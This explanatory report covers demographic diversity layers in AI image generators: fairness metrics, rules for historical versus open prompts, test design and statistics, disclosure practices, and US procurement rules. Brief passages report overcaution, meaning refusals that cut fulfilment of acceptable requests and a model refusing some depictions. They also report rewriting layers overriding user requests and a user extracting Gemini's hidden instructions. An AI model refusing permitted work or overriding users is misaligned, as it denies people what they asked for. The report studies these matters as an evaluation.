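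Suppose the target is 25% each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and a system returns 50 white men and 50 Black women. Half the people are women and half are Black, so the gap is zero for gender and race considered separately. But every generated picture shows either a white man or a Black woman, compared with only half the reference pictures. MPR is therefore 0.5, which shows that Black men and white women are missing.

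The researchers compared several methods on portraits of people in different occupations. Lower scores are better, and the scale differs from the one in the example.

| Method | Gender alone | Gender, age and race together |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning to reduce MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Fair Diffusion was set up here to correct only gender, so its weak result in the last column is expected. Still, a developer that reported only gender would have announced a success. The researchers' own method had an advantage because they trained it on the same measure they used to score it.

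With 27 attributes there are more than seven billion possible groups, and nobody could generate enough pictures to count them all, so a maker has to decide how many attributes to combine when checking a model's pictures.

Any fault in the reference pictures also carries over to MPR. Fair Diffusion drew the programmers of the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, as about half men, although all of them were women. The researchers used the top 100 Google image results as the historical target, and Fair Diffusion's pictures scored 0.32 against it. Against a reference of women only, an even split would have scored at least 0.5. The search results must therefore have included people whom the software counted as men, and a model that correctly drew only women would have scored worse for it. For historical questions, the target should come from the historical record, not a search engine.

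### A rule for each type of request

The most defensible default is one that the maker sets, that users can see and change, and that applies only to attributes the request leaves open. If an open prompt names a place, its resident population is a good starting point because it doesn't depend on how finely the maker divides the categories or on whom employers have hired. That population is almost evenly split by gender, so using it instead of equal shares mainly affects race. If the prompt names no place, the maker has to choose a population and say which.

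The other types of request need other rules.

| Type of request | What may vary | Source of the target | When unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("a doctor") | Gender, race and adult age | The user's setting, or else the residents of the place named or of a stated default region | Show a range |
| Attribute stated ("a Black teacher") | Everything except the stated attribute | The user's words, then the rule for open requests | Ask, if the words conflict |
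| Attribute implied by a word ("a pope") | Attributes that the word leaves open, such as race | The word's definition or the institution's rules | Ask |
| Named person ("Ezekiel Gillespie") | Pose and setting, but not race or gender | Portraits and biographical records | Add a note on what is unknown |
| Historical group with a known mix ("the ENIAC programmers") | Pose and other details that the record leaves open | Records of the members | Add a note |
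| Historical group with a disputed or partly recorded mix ("Roman soldiers") | Appearance, within what the evidence supports | Scholarship on the place and period | Show a range and add a note |
| Fiction or deliberate counterfactual ("a female pope in a novel") | Whatever the user changes | The user's words, then the record for everything else | Ask whether the user wants fiction |

The choice in the last column between showing a range of images and asking a question depends on how serious a mistake would be. Looking at four different doctors is quicker than answering a question, and none of them is wrong. A range of popes could include errors, so a question is better there. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) gives two sensible rules for asking. The system shouldn't ask for anything the user has already provided, and its questions should reduce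 its uncertainty about the picture. The paper's prototype also displays its assumptions in a diagram that the user can edit, which would suit a user who wants to correct them without a conversation.

For open requests, the maker also needs to state how far the results may differ from the target, since no small set of pictures will match it exactly. Smith and colleagues call a target with such a limit "threshold fairness" and found few papers that set one. In an earlier audit they cite, the results for only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

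### Three hard cases

Roman soldiers were men, so gender is fixed, but their ancestry is only partly known. The army recruited across the empire and didn't record soldiers by modern racial categories. Inscriptions show where some units came from. On Hadrian's Wall in northern Britain, a unit of archers originally raised in Syria served at Carvoran, and a unit of Moors from North Africa served at Burgh by Sands in the third century. One ancient biography describes an "Ethiopian" soldier near the Wall, but it belongs to a collection that historians consider unreliable.

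This evidence supports some variety in a picture of a garrison on the Wall, but it doesn't give percentages. A unit's name doesn't show what each man in it looked like either, since units often took local recruits later on. A layer that drew evenly from worldwide racial groups would go well beyond the evidence, for instance by making a quarter of the soldiers East Asian. DivBench errs in the other direction by treating a legionary's race as fixed. A system should vary the soldiers' appearance across the regions that supplied the army, narrow the range if the user gives a place or date, and add a note that the exact mix is unknown.

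All 56 signers of the US Declaration of Independence were men of European descent, so a system shouldn't vary race or gender among them. This restriction doesn't apply to other people in the scene. For example, Robert Hemmings, an enslaved teenager, was with Thomas Jefferson in Philadelphia in 1776, so he could accurately appear in a picture of Jefferson's lodgings.

Getting race and gender right doesn't make the whole picture accurate. Most of the delegates signed the Declaration of Independence on 2 August 1776, not on 4 July, and some signed later still. John Trumbull's painting in the US Capitol, which many people take for the signing, shows the drafting committee presenting its text. A generator that imitates the painting will probably show the wrong event, so a note with the image would help.

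The wording of the request matters too. One of Shaw and colleagues' participants asked for "the signing of the Declaration of Independence" and resisted the racially varied pictures that the rewriting version produced. The version with Wikipedia sources also returned non-white people, but it linked them to Haiti's declaration. The participant then realised that the prompt hadn't named a country. A system could reasonably assume that such a prompt means the US declaration and tell the user so. Mixing people from different countries' declarations in one picture would be wrong whichever declaration the user meant.

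If a user asks for "an all-female retelling of the signing", the system should draw women, because the word "retelling" makes it clear that the user wants fiction. A 2022 Broadway revival of the musical *1776* did something similar, casting women, transgender and non-binary performers as the delegates.

Race is harder, because the user hasn't mentioned it. Shaw and colleagues cite the musical *Hamilton*, in which people of colour play the founders, as evidence that audiences can welcome a deliberate departure from the historical record. But its makers chose that departure themselves, whereas a user who has changed one fact hasn't agreed to change the others. The system should therefore keep the recorded ancestry by default and offer a mixed cast as an option.

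If the user had written only "the women who signed the Declaration of Independence", they could want fiction or be mistaken, so the system should explain that no woman signed and ask which picture they want.

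## How can both kinds of error be tested?

A developer with a rule for each type of request still has to check that the system follows it. OpenAI did some of this checking when it moved image generation into GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives results for GPT-4o and the older DALL·E 3 on two tests, one for pictures that vary too little and one for pictures that vary when they shouldn't.

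### OpenAI's two tests

The first test used open prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and about groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI measured the overall share of each gender and race. It also ran each prompt 20 times and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender or race. A third measure, entropy, is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups have equal shares.

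The second test, for "ahistorical and unrealistic" pictures, used prompts with only one correct answer, such as "The founding fathers". Its score was the percentage of the time the people shown had the expected attributes.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals shown as men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 |
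| Individuals shown as white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Race entropy, individuals | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Groups: share of people shown as men | 61% | 56% |
| Ahistorical test: attributes as expected | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better on both tests, so its greater variety on open prompts did not come with more errors on fixed ones. The individuals it drew were still 79% male, and many prompts were more one-sided than that average. If every prompt had produced 79% men and 21% women, about 99% of the prompts would have shown both genders within 20 pictures. Only 46% did, and for the rest GPT-4o drew the same gender in all 20 pictures.

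It is also easy to score well on the count of varied prompts. A model that draws women in only 5% of its pictures has a 64% chance of drawing at least one woman in 20 pictures. Entropy is a stricter measure, since a set of 19 men and one woman scores only 0.29.

The ahistorical test is harder to assess because OpenAI published only two example prompts and did not report how many pictures it used or how it labelled them. If it used 100 pictures per model, the 95% intervals would run from about 85% to 96% for DALL·E 3 and from 92% to 99% for GPT-4o, so the improvement could be due to chance. With 1,000 pictures the intervals would be 90% to 94% and 96% to 98%, and the improvement would be clear.

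Of the two examples, "The founding fathers" tests factual fidelity, while "A stereotypical Indian person" tests prompt fidelity because it states the ancestry. If most of the prompts stated the attribute, a model could score 97% and still do badly on historical prompts.

OpenAI left out prompts in which the user specifies the attributes. For those prompts, it expects the model to follow the user "even if that means being historically inaccurate". This rule is sensible for a novelist who wants a female pope, but OpenAI published no score for how well the model follows it. A model that always overrode such requests would therefore lose no points on either test.

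### What counts as a fact in a picture

A test of fixed prompts needs an answer key that separates facts from habits of illustration. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as something that people can verify objectively from the picture, using reliable sources if necessary. It is a fact that a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a bent shape, but the red that diagrams often use for oxygen is only a convention. The facts can also depend on the date. The Statue of Liberty is green today, but a picture of it in 1890 should show it copper-brown.

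The same distinction between fact and convention applies to pictures of people. A picture of a pope should show a man, but giving him white hair is only a convention. Illustrators often give Vikings horned helmets, although archaeologists have found no evidence that Vikings wore them in battle. Requiring every Roman legionary to look northern European in an answer key would also mistake a convention for a fact.

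Lim and colleagues built a system that tries to keep conventions out of the answer key. A language model lists the facts that a prompt implies, and a vision model lists what a reference picture shows. The system merges the two lists, removes conventions and incidental details, and turns each remaining fact into a yes-or-no question. A vision model then answers the questions from the generated picture alone.

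The vision model can also answer "unknown", for instance if the relevant part of the picture is blurred or hidden. This would be useful for a soldier seen from behind. The system gives half a point for "unknown", but a demographic test should count these answers separately, because otherwise a generator that hid every face would score 50%.

Lim and colleagues checked the system by comparing its scores for real and generated pictures of the same subject. On 99 history prompts, the real picture scored at least as high as the generated one 83% of the time, compared with 72% and 53% for two older methods. This is a weak check because ties count as successes, so a method that gave every picture the same score would get 100%. The researchers also compared the system with human ratings, but only on 20 pairs of pictures of products and cultural subjects.

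Another approach is to compare each generated picture with a real one. Huang, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *T2I-FactualBench*, using 3,000 prompts covering 1,600 animals, buildings, foods and other subjects. GPT-4o judged whether the shape, colour, texture and details were right. Its scores agreed better with human ratings when it could see the real picture (a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.44 without it).

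This could work for a named person such as Ezekiel Gillespie, and 132 of the subjects are individuals. It works less well for "a pope", since an accurate picture of one pope may look nothing like a photograph of another. The test would also need separate questions and scores for race and gender, because each of the four judgments counts equally and a portrait with the wrong skin colour could still score 75%.

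### Building the test

The tester should write the prompts and expected answers before generating any pictures. DoFaiR and DivBench can supply some of the prompts, but their labels need checking. DivBench, for example, treats the race of a "suffragette" as fixed, although Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja, was a prominent suffragette in Britain.

Each fixed prompt should be paired with an open prompt that has nearly the same wording, so that any difference in the results comes from the detail that fixes the attribute. Each open prompt also needs several wordings, because small changes can greatly affect the results and testing only one would be misleading. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion. The prompt "A photo with the face of a person" produced 54.8% women,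 but changing "a person" to "one person" produced 22.6%, and changing it to "an individual" produced 18.6%.

The full set should include five kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "a religious leader blessing a crowd" | A mix of people close to the declared target |
| Fixed | "a pope blessing a crowd" | The pope is a man |
| Fixed, against the stereotype | "the ENIAC programmers at work" | The programmers are women |
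| Explicit override | "a female pope, for the cover of a novel" | The pope is a woman |
| No people | "a potato king on a tiny throne" | No human beings |

The test includes programmers because a model that draws men for every prompt would otherwise score perfectly on accuracy. The override prompt tests whether the system follows a request for fiction, and the potato prompt tests whether it adds people nobody requested.

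The tester then runs every prompt twice, once with the diversity layer on and once with it off, using the same starting noise if the generator allows it. Without the second run, the tester can't tell whether the layer caused an error or the generator would have made it anyway. Usually only the developer can run this comparison.

Since both runs use the same prompts, the tester should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose there are 200 fixed prompts with one picture each. Both runs produce errors on the same 8 prompts, and the layer causes 10 other errors and corrects 2. The error rate is 5% with the layer off and 9% with it on. If the tester treats the two runs as unrelated samples, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.12).

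McNemar's test uses only the 12 prompts on which the runs disagree. If the layer made no difference to the error rate, it would be as likely to correct an error as to cause one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. The same pictures therefore give much stronger evidence against the layer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) uses this test to compare how often new and old models produce forbidden images, but it has no demographic results.

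If the system rewrites prompts, the tester should score each picture against both the user's words and the rewritten prompt, because comparing the two scores helps to locate the fault.

| Matches the user's request | Matches the rewritten prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No error |
| No | Yes | The rewriting step changed the request |
| No | No | The generator failed, and the rewriting step may have too |
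| Yes | No | The generator ignored a bad rewrite |

A female pope might fall in the second row, where changing the generator would not help. The last row would look like a success to the user, but the rewriting step has a fault, and a generator that followed the rewritten prompt more closely would produce an error.

Finally, the tester should report the results for each kind of prompt separately, because an average can hide differences that matter to users. Suppose one system is accurate on every fixed prompt but shows a suitable range on only 40% of open ones, while another succeeds on 70% of each. Both average 70%, but a history teacher should choose the first and an advertiser of present-day jobs might prefer the second. DivBench's combined score had this problem with Firefly.

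OpenAI already reports two opposing errors separately when it tests its safety rules. In one test of GPT-4o, letting the chatbot refuse requests raised the score for avoiding forbidden pictures from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for fulfilling acceptable requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. Averaging the two scores would have shown a decline and hidden the improvement in safety.

### How many pictures are enough

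A tester who generates 20 popes and sees no women may conclude that the problem is solved. But if the true error rate is π, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent pictures is (1 − π)ⁿ, which can be high even when π is not zero. Doctors face the same problem when a small drug trial shows no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

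highest rate = 1 − α^(1/n)

If 20 pictures of popes contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 13.9%, or about one in seven, at 95% confidence. This limit is 1 − α^(1/20), where α is 0.05.

| Pictures with no errors | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a test finds no errors, a common shortcut in drug safety is to divide 3 by the number of cases to get an upper limit on the error rate. This gives 15% for 20 pictures and 1% for 300, so a developer that wants to show an error rate below 1% needs about 300 pictures without a mistake. If one picture is wrong, the developer needs 473 in total to support the same claim.

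The usual formula for error bars doesn't work here because it multiplies the observed accuracy by the observed error rate, so a perfect score gives an error bar of zero however few pictures there are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula is unreliable for small tests in general. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, another standard formula, or a Bayesian interval. For 20 correct pictures out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

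All these calculations assume that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same prompt may not be. Suppose a tester reaches 300 by making 20 pictures for each of 15 historical roles. If a context gate always makes the same decision for the same prompt, the test has checked only 15 decisions. Even if the test finds no errors, the gate could still misclassify up to 18% of such prompts. To show that it misclassifies fewer than 1%, the tester needs about 300 different fixed prompts, far more than the 40 in DivBench.

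Open prompts need large samples because 20 pictures are too few to distinguish an even split from a moderate skew. A model that draws men and women equally often will produce anywhere from 6 to 14 women in most sets of that size. With 400 pictures, the observed share of women will usually be within five percentage points of the model's true share.

Comparing two models also takes many prompts. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) tests variety in images of objects such as cakes and bridges, not people. When the researchers drastically cut the number of objects tested, they could no longer detect differences between two versions of Google's Imagen.

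### When the classifier is wrong

Labeling thousands of pictures by hand is tedious, so most testers use an attribute classifier instead, and its mistakes affect the measured accuracy. If a generator draws every pope correctly but the classifier misreads one picture in ten, the generator will appear to be about 90% accurate. The problem is worse for pictures of groups, like those in DoFaiR, because there are more faces to misread.

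Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for language models that grade written answers, and it also works for pictures:

measured accuracy = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

θ = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true accuracy, q₁ is the chance that the classifier accepts a correct picture, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, a generator with a true accuracy of 90% will score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The second formula turns the 82% back into 90%.

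Classifier errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. In this example, a five-point improvement would look like a four-point one. If a classifier accepts 97% of correct pictures, a perfect generator would score 97%. GPT-4o's result on the ahistorical test could therefore be the highest score that OpenAI's method allows, but OpenAI has not published the information needed to check.

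Classification errors can distort the results for open prompts just as badly. Teo and colleagues tested StyleGAN2, an older generator of faces, using pictures that people had also labelled. The human labels showed 64.2% women, but one classifier found only 53.2%, which made a skewed generator look nearly balanced. The classifier's average accuracy was 86%, but it was more accurate for men (92%) than for women (80%). A correction like the one above brought the estimate to 63.6%. Even a classifier with an average accuracy of 97% gave an estimate about three points off. Some earlier papers had reported gains in fairness smaller than this, so those gains may not have been real.

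To apply the correction, the tester has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from pictures that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. If the generator is almost always right and both classifier rates are near 0.9, using 200 pictures labelled correct leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way on the corrected error rate, which is too wide to confirm a rate below 1%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 5,400 labels, so it would be much less work to have people check the 300 test pictures directly.

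They could save more time by checking only the pictures that the classifier rejects. If the generator made no errors, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would reject about 30 of 300 pictures, and a person could quickly confirm that all 30 were fine. The classifier would miss about a tenth of any real errors, which would raise the upper limit only from 1% to about 1.1%.

The human labels have to cover the same kinds of picture as the test. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that an older Stable Diffusion model, SDXL, made 93% of its scenes of the 17th century look like engravings. For the 1910s, all three models they tested produced mostly black-and-white pictures. A classifier trained on modern photographs may be less accurate on both, and skin tone is hard to judge in black and white. The researchers discarded labels with a confidence below 0.7, but this may remove some groups more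 often than others.

The classifier may also be less accurate with the diversity layer on, because the pictures then include more of the groups that it recognises poorly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether a comparison used one set of human labels for every system. Here the tester should estimate the classifier's accuracy separately with the layer on and with it off, and for each group.

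### Apparent race and disputed records

Even a perfect classifier would measure only how people in pictures look. A generated person has no ancestry or gender identity, so "Black woman" in a table of results means that most viewers would probably see a Black woman. Appearance is enough to check a portrait of Gillespie, whom viewers should recognise as a Black man. It is less adequate for open prompts, where part of the aim is for people to feel represented. A classifier with two gender categories can't count non-binary people, and changing the racial categories changes the result. OpenAI used seven racial categories and DivBench used four, so their figures for racial variety aren't comparable.

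Measuring skin tone avoids some of these problems and can reveal what racial labels miss. In OpenAI's test of open prompts, the share of individuals labelled Black rose from 0% with DALL·E 3 to 19% with GPT-4o, but the share with "very dark" skin, the darkest of four categories, was 0% for both. Reporting only race would have made GPT-4o's range look broader than it was.

The answer key can also be wrong or incomplete. In 1943 the German army had a legion of a few thousand Indians, recruited mostly from prisoners of war, but a tester might assume that nobody of Indian descent fought in it. A picture of an Indian man in German uniform could therefore be accurate, though it would be a very misleading default for an army of millions. The key should state whether it covers everyone who could appear or only typical members of the group, and a separate prompt could ask for the legion by name.

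For contested cases, at least two historians should independently write the expected answers and cite their sources. A language model's estimates are no substitute. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, who use such estimates, offer them only as one way to evaluate a picture, not as a standard for depicting the past. If the historians disagree about a prompt, the tester should leave it out of the accuracy score and report separately whether the pictures stay within the range the evidence supports.

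## What should users and buyers be told about the hidden step?

The most informative way to test a diversity layer is to run the same prompts with it on and off, but usually only the developer can do that. Disclosure can give outsiders some of the same ability. Someone who asked for a pope and got a woman wants to know what went wrong and how to get the right picture. A school or government department choosing between two generators wants to know how often each one makes this kind of mistake across thousands of requests.

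| What the maker discloses | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The rewritten prompt, beside the picture | Whether the system added or removed an attribute | Changes made in training or after the rewriting |
| A switch that turns variation off | Whether a separate step changes the people shown | Habits the model learned in training |
| A written policy with a target | Whether counted results match the stated aim | How the system tries to reach it |
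| Test results for open and fixed prompts | How often each kind of error occurs | The cause of an error in one picture |
| Notice of changes | Whether old test results still apply | The effect of the change, until someone tests it |
| A way to report mistakes | Whether the maker fixes the faults it hears about | How common the faults are |

### What each disclosure can and can't settle

OpenAI's interface for developers returned a "revised prompt" with each DALL·E 3 image. If "a pope" has become "a South Asian woman dressed as the pope", anyone who reads the revised prompt can see that the rewriting step caused the error. But the interface gives that text to the developer, so someone using a greeting-card app built on DALL·E 3 would see it only if the developer passed it on. With newer models that generate images themselves, the whole conversation may influence the image, so a displayed prompt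 may explain only part of the result.

A switch that turns demographic variation off lets outsiders repeat the developer's comparison. Suppose a tester requests 50 popes with variation on and 50 with it off, and gets ten women in the first set and none in the second. If the switch had no effect, a split that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 840 tests.

The maker has to explain what "off" means, though. Deleting an instruction doesn't undo fine-tuning, so a model that learned in training to vary the people it draws could still draw female popes with the switch off. A switch can also turn off too much. Google has let developers disable prompt rewriting for Imagen, but disabling it removes added detail about lighting and setting along with any added demographics.

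A written policy is useful only if it's specific enough for people to tell when a model has broken it. OpenAI's March 2025 card for GPT-4o image generation has one rule for when a user states someone's attributes and another for when the user leaves them out. In the first case the model should follow the user, which anyone can test by asking for a female pope. In the second it should reflect "a relevant range of possibilities", but it's hard to tell whether a model that draws 95 male doctors and five female ones obeys that rule. If the rule gave a target and a permitted margin, anyone could check by counting the pictures.

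The same card describes an eventual goal of making open prompts "more localized to any one user's particular location". If OpenAI does this, users will also need to know when the system has used their location. Otherwise, people in Lagos and Oslo could type "a doctor", get different results, and each post a screenshot as evidence of bias.

User reports can reveal errors too rare for a planned test to find. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in a million showed a false race or gender, there would be 4,000 such images a week, but a test of 300 would almost certainly miss the problem. A report should include the original request, any rewritten prompt and the model version, or the company will have only the sort of evidence the Gemini screenshots provided. Reports can't replace counting, however, because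 people are much more likely to report a picture of a female pope than another picture of a white doctor.

### Reasons for keeping it hidden

A generator's instructions may contain safety rules as well as demographic ones, and publishing safety rules can help people evade them. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 give some idea of the risk. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the model's ordinary mode made 685. A prompt filter and an image filter together missed 27 of these, and the image filter alone would have missed 87. If publishing the rules let attackers get past the prompt filter every time, about three times as many forbidden images would get through.

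That's a good reason to withhold the filter's rules, but it doesn't apply to an instruction to vary the gender of doctors. Someone who knows about that instruction can get around it by typing "a male doctor", which OpenAI allows anyway. The leaked DALL·E 3 instructions mixed the two kinds of rule, with one about descent and gender and another for removing the names of public figures, but a maker could separate them before publishing. Secrecy may not last long in any case, since Gostev got Gemini to reveal its added ethnicities about a week after launch.

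A more ordinary objection is that showing the rewritten prompt would add clutter. It can fill a paragraph, mostly about scenery, and few people want to read that under every picture. A short label such as "gender and ancestry varied" would take up little space, with the full text one click away and a button to try again without the change. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, people felt more in control when they could choose between interpretations, which supports the button more than the label.

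A maker may also want to avoid naming a target because any figure will give critics something to attack. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its measurements didn't imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race. But it also planned to increase entropy, which is highest when every group has an equal share, though it didn't expect its models to reach either extreme. In effect, it has an unpublished target somewhere between the present skew and equal shares.

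### What OpenAI's cards no longer report

| Subject of OpenAI's card | Variety on open prompts | Accuracy on fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Part of a combined score for rewritten prompts | Not reported separately |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Results for gender, race and skin tone | One score for "ahistorical and unrealistic" pictures |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | None | None |
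| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | None | None |

In the 2025 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its pictures were still skewed towards men and promised improvements "in the coming months", partly by adding more diverse examples to later training. It named entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results as its main measures of progress. The cards for 2.0 and 2.5 give neither figure, so readers can't use them to check whether the improvements happened.

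OpenAI hasn't explained the omission in either card. One possible reason for leaving out the accuracy test is that GPT-4o "saturates" it, as the company wrote, meaning the model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. A harder set of historical prompts would have solved that problem. Saturation can't fully explain why the results for open prompts disappeared too. GPT-4o had reached the maximum on some of them, such as the share of group prompts that gave more than one gender, but its pictures of individuals were still far from an even mix.

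The 2025 scores are a poor guide for buyers of the new models. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can reason about a request before drawing, which makes it a different system from the one tested.

The 2.5 card shows that OpenAI could easily report more. OpenAI compared three models in nine policy areas, including hate, politics and a mixed category that covers religious figures, and marked the statistically significant differences. The tests count images that break the company's rules, but an inaccurate image of a pope may not break any of them. Two more sets of results, one for open prompts and one for fixed prompts, would fit the same format.

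Both 2026 cards give more detail on provenance, the record of where an image came from. ChatGPT Images 2.5 attaches metadata in an industry format called C2PA and uses SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These can help a viewer tell that AI made an image, but not whether the system changed the request. A maker could also record any such change in the metadata, although a screenshot would usually lose it.

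OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. Its index of cards, *Deployment safety*, has a one-line summary of the new card, which lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. The summary doesn't mention demographic results, but the card may still include them.

### The US order and its exception for disclosure

The US federal government, a very large buyer, now has rules that bear directly on hidden changes. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Without naming Google, the order cites a model that gave historical figures, including Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope, the wrong race or sex in its images. It also cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races.

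Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", applies when a user wants factual information or analysis. The model must be truthful, give priority to historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This principle would support adding a note to a picture of Roman soldiers, and it allows a female pope for a novelist, who isn't asking for facts. The order doesn't address whether someone who types only "a pope" is seeking factual information.

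Under the second principle, "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

Under the more lenient of two readings of that exception, a diversity layer is acceptable if users can easily find out about it. The order's implementation instructions support this reading, because they describe the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". They also let a vendor comply by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), specifications, evaluations or other documents.

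On a strict reading of the order, disclosure isn't enough. The exception is in the sentence about developers' judgments, but the sentence before it bans manipulation in favour of DEI and has no exception. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could describe any diversity layer, even one that varies only the doctors.

The lenient reading seems more likely, since the instructions on disclosure would be of little use if a disclosed judgment were still forbidden. Under either reading, giving a false picture to someone who wanted the facts would violate the truth-seeking principle, which has no exception for disclosed errors.

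Supporters of the order can point to its limits. It covers federal purchases, not what companies offer the public, and it directs officials to allow for technical limitations, avoid excessive detail and, where practicable, not demand sensitive data such as model weights. Critics can reply that its definition of DEI includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", so the government is deciding which ideas count as ideology in a rule meant to ensure neutrality.

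The order also applies unequally to the two kinds of demographic error. Developers deliberately add a layer that varies people, so the second principle can apply to it. A narrow default may come unintentionally from the training data, and the ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments wouldn't cover it. A vendor that breaks its contract and fails to correct the problem may have to pay to remove its model. A cautious company could therefore drop variation from all its products, including public ones, rather than maintain a separate government version.

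### What vendors must supply

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Its director set out the requirements on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, including a process for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

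Agencies have to request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy; a card describing the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way for users to send feedback, which can be a general email inbox. They can also ask about system prompts, filters, bias tests and their methods, and any changes a reseller has made to the model.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* turned the memorandum into a contract clause that is stricter in several ways.

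| Information | OMB memorandum | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | An agency may ask for them | The vendor describes the important ones on request |
| Bias tests | An agency may ask for results and methods | The vendor must run tests, update them and provide summaries on request |
| Reports of bad outputs | The vendor must accept them | The vendor must also have a process for dealing with them |
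| Changes to the system | Agencies should consider asking for updates | The vendor must give written notice before important changes |
| The rewritten prompt for each picture | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of this information goes to the agency and may not help the person using the model. A contracting officer could have a description of the system prompt on file while an employee who types "a pope" sees only the picture. The order's exception covers judgments "readily accessible to the end user", and a document in a contract file hardly qualifies. The user guidance could qualify if it explained when the system varies the demographics of the people it depicts and how to stop it from doing so.

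It's also unclear how far the rules apply to images, although images helped prompt them. The order defines a large language model by its ability to generate "natural-language responses". GPT-4o fits the definition because it produces both text and images. Imagen 2 produced only images, so it would not fit, but the chatbot that probably rewrote its prompts would. For separate image tools, Vought told agencies to use the memorandum "where practicable" as a guide to what documents to request. Agencies can choose whether to apply the full requirements to those tools.

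The Department of Energy went further. Its clause covers "AI systems" as well as language models, and its definition of generative AI includes images. One passage in the letter is narrower, requiring the clause only for systems that use a language model and any others the agency selects. The letter applies only where AI is a main part of what the department is buying. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

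The department's clause also defines neutrality differently. The system must not systematically favour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, although a user can explicitly request a particular perspective. The clause doesn't mention DEI or repeat the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find, so it gives less support than the order to a vendor that wants to rely on disclosure alone.

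On the other hand, the clause requires vendors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Demographic bias could include a narrow default, such as the nearly all-white sets that Balestri got from four bare prompts. The rule began partly as a response to over-diversification, but it could therefore lead a vendor to test for under-diversification too. The clause doesn't set a target, so the department and the vendor would have to agree on what counts as a bad result.

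If a vendor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure for future purchases or pursue other remedies, including ending the contract. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have publicly penalised a vendor under these rules over pictures of people. Enforcement could stay private, because it begins with a written notice to the vendor and a chance to correct the fault.

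### What European law requires of recommenders

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of recommender systems a right to an explanation, whether or not a government is the customer. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out, in plain language in their terms and conditions, "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" and any options for changing them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A service using Steck's method would probably have to mention relevance, the target mix and the balance between them, but not the exact value of λ.

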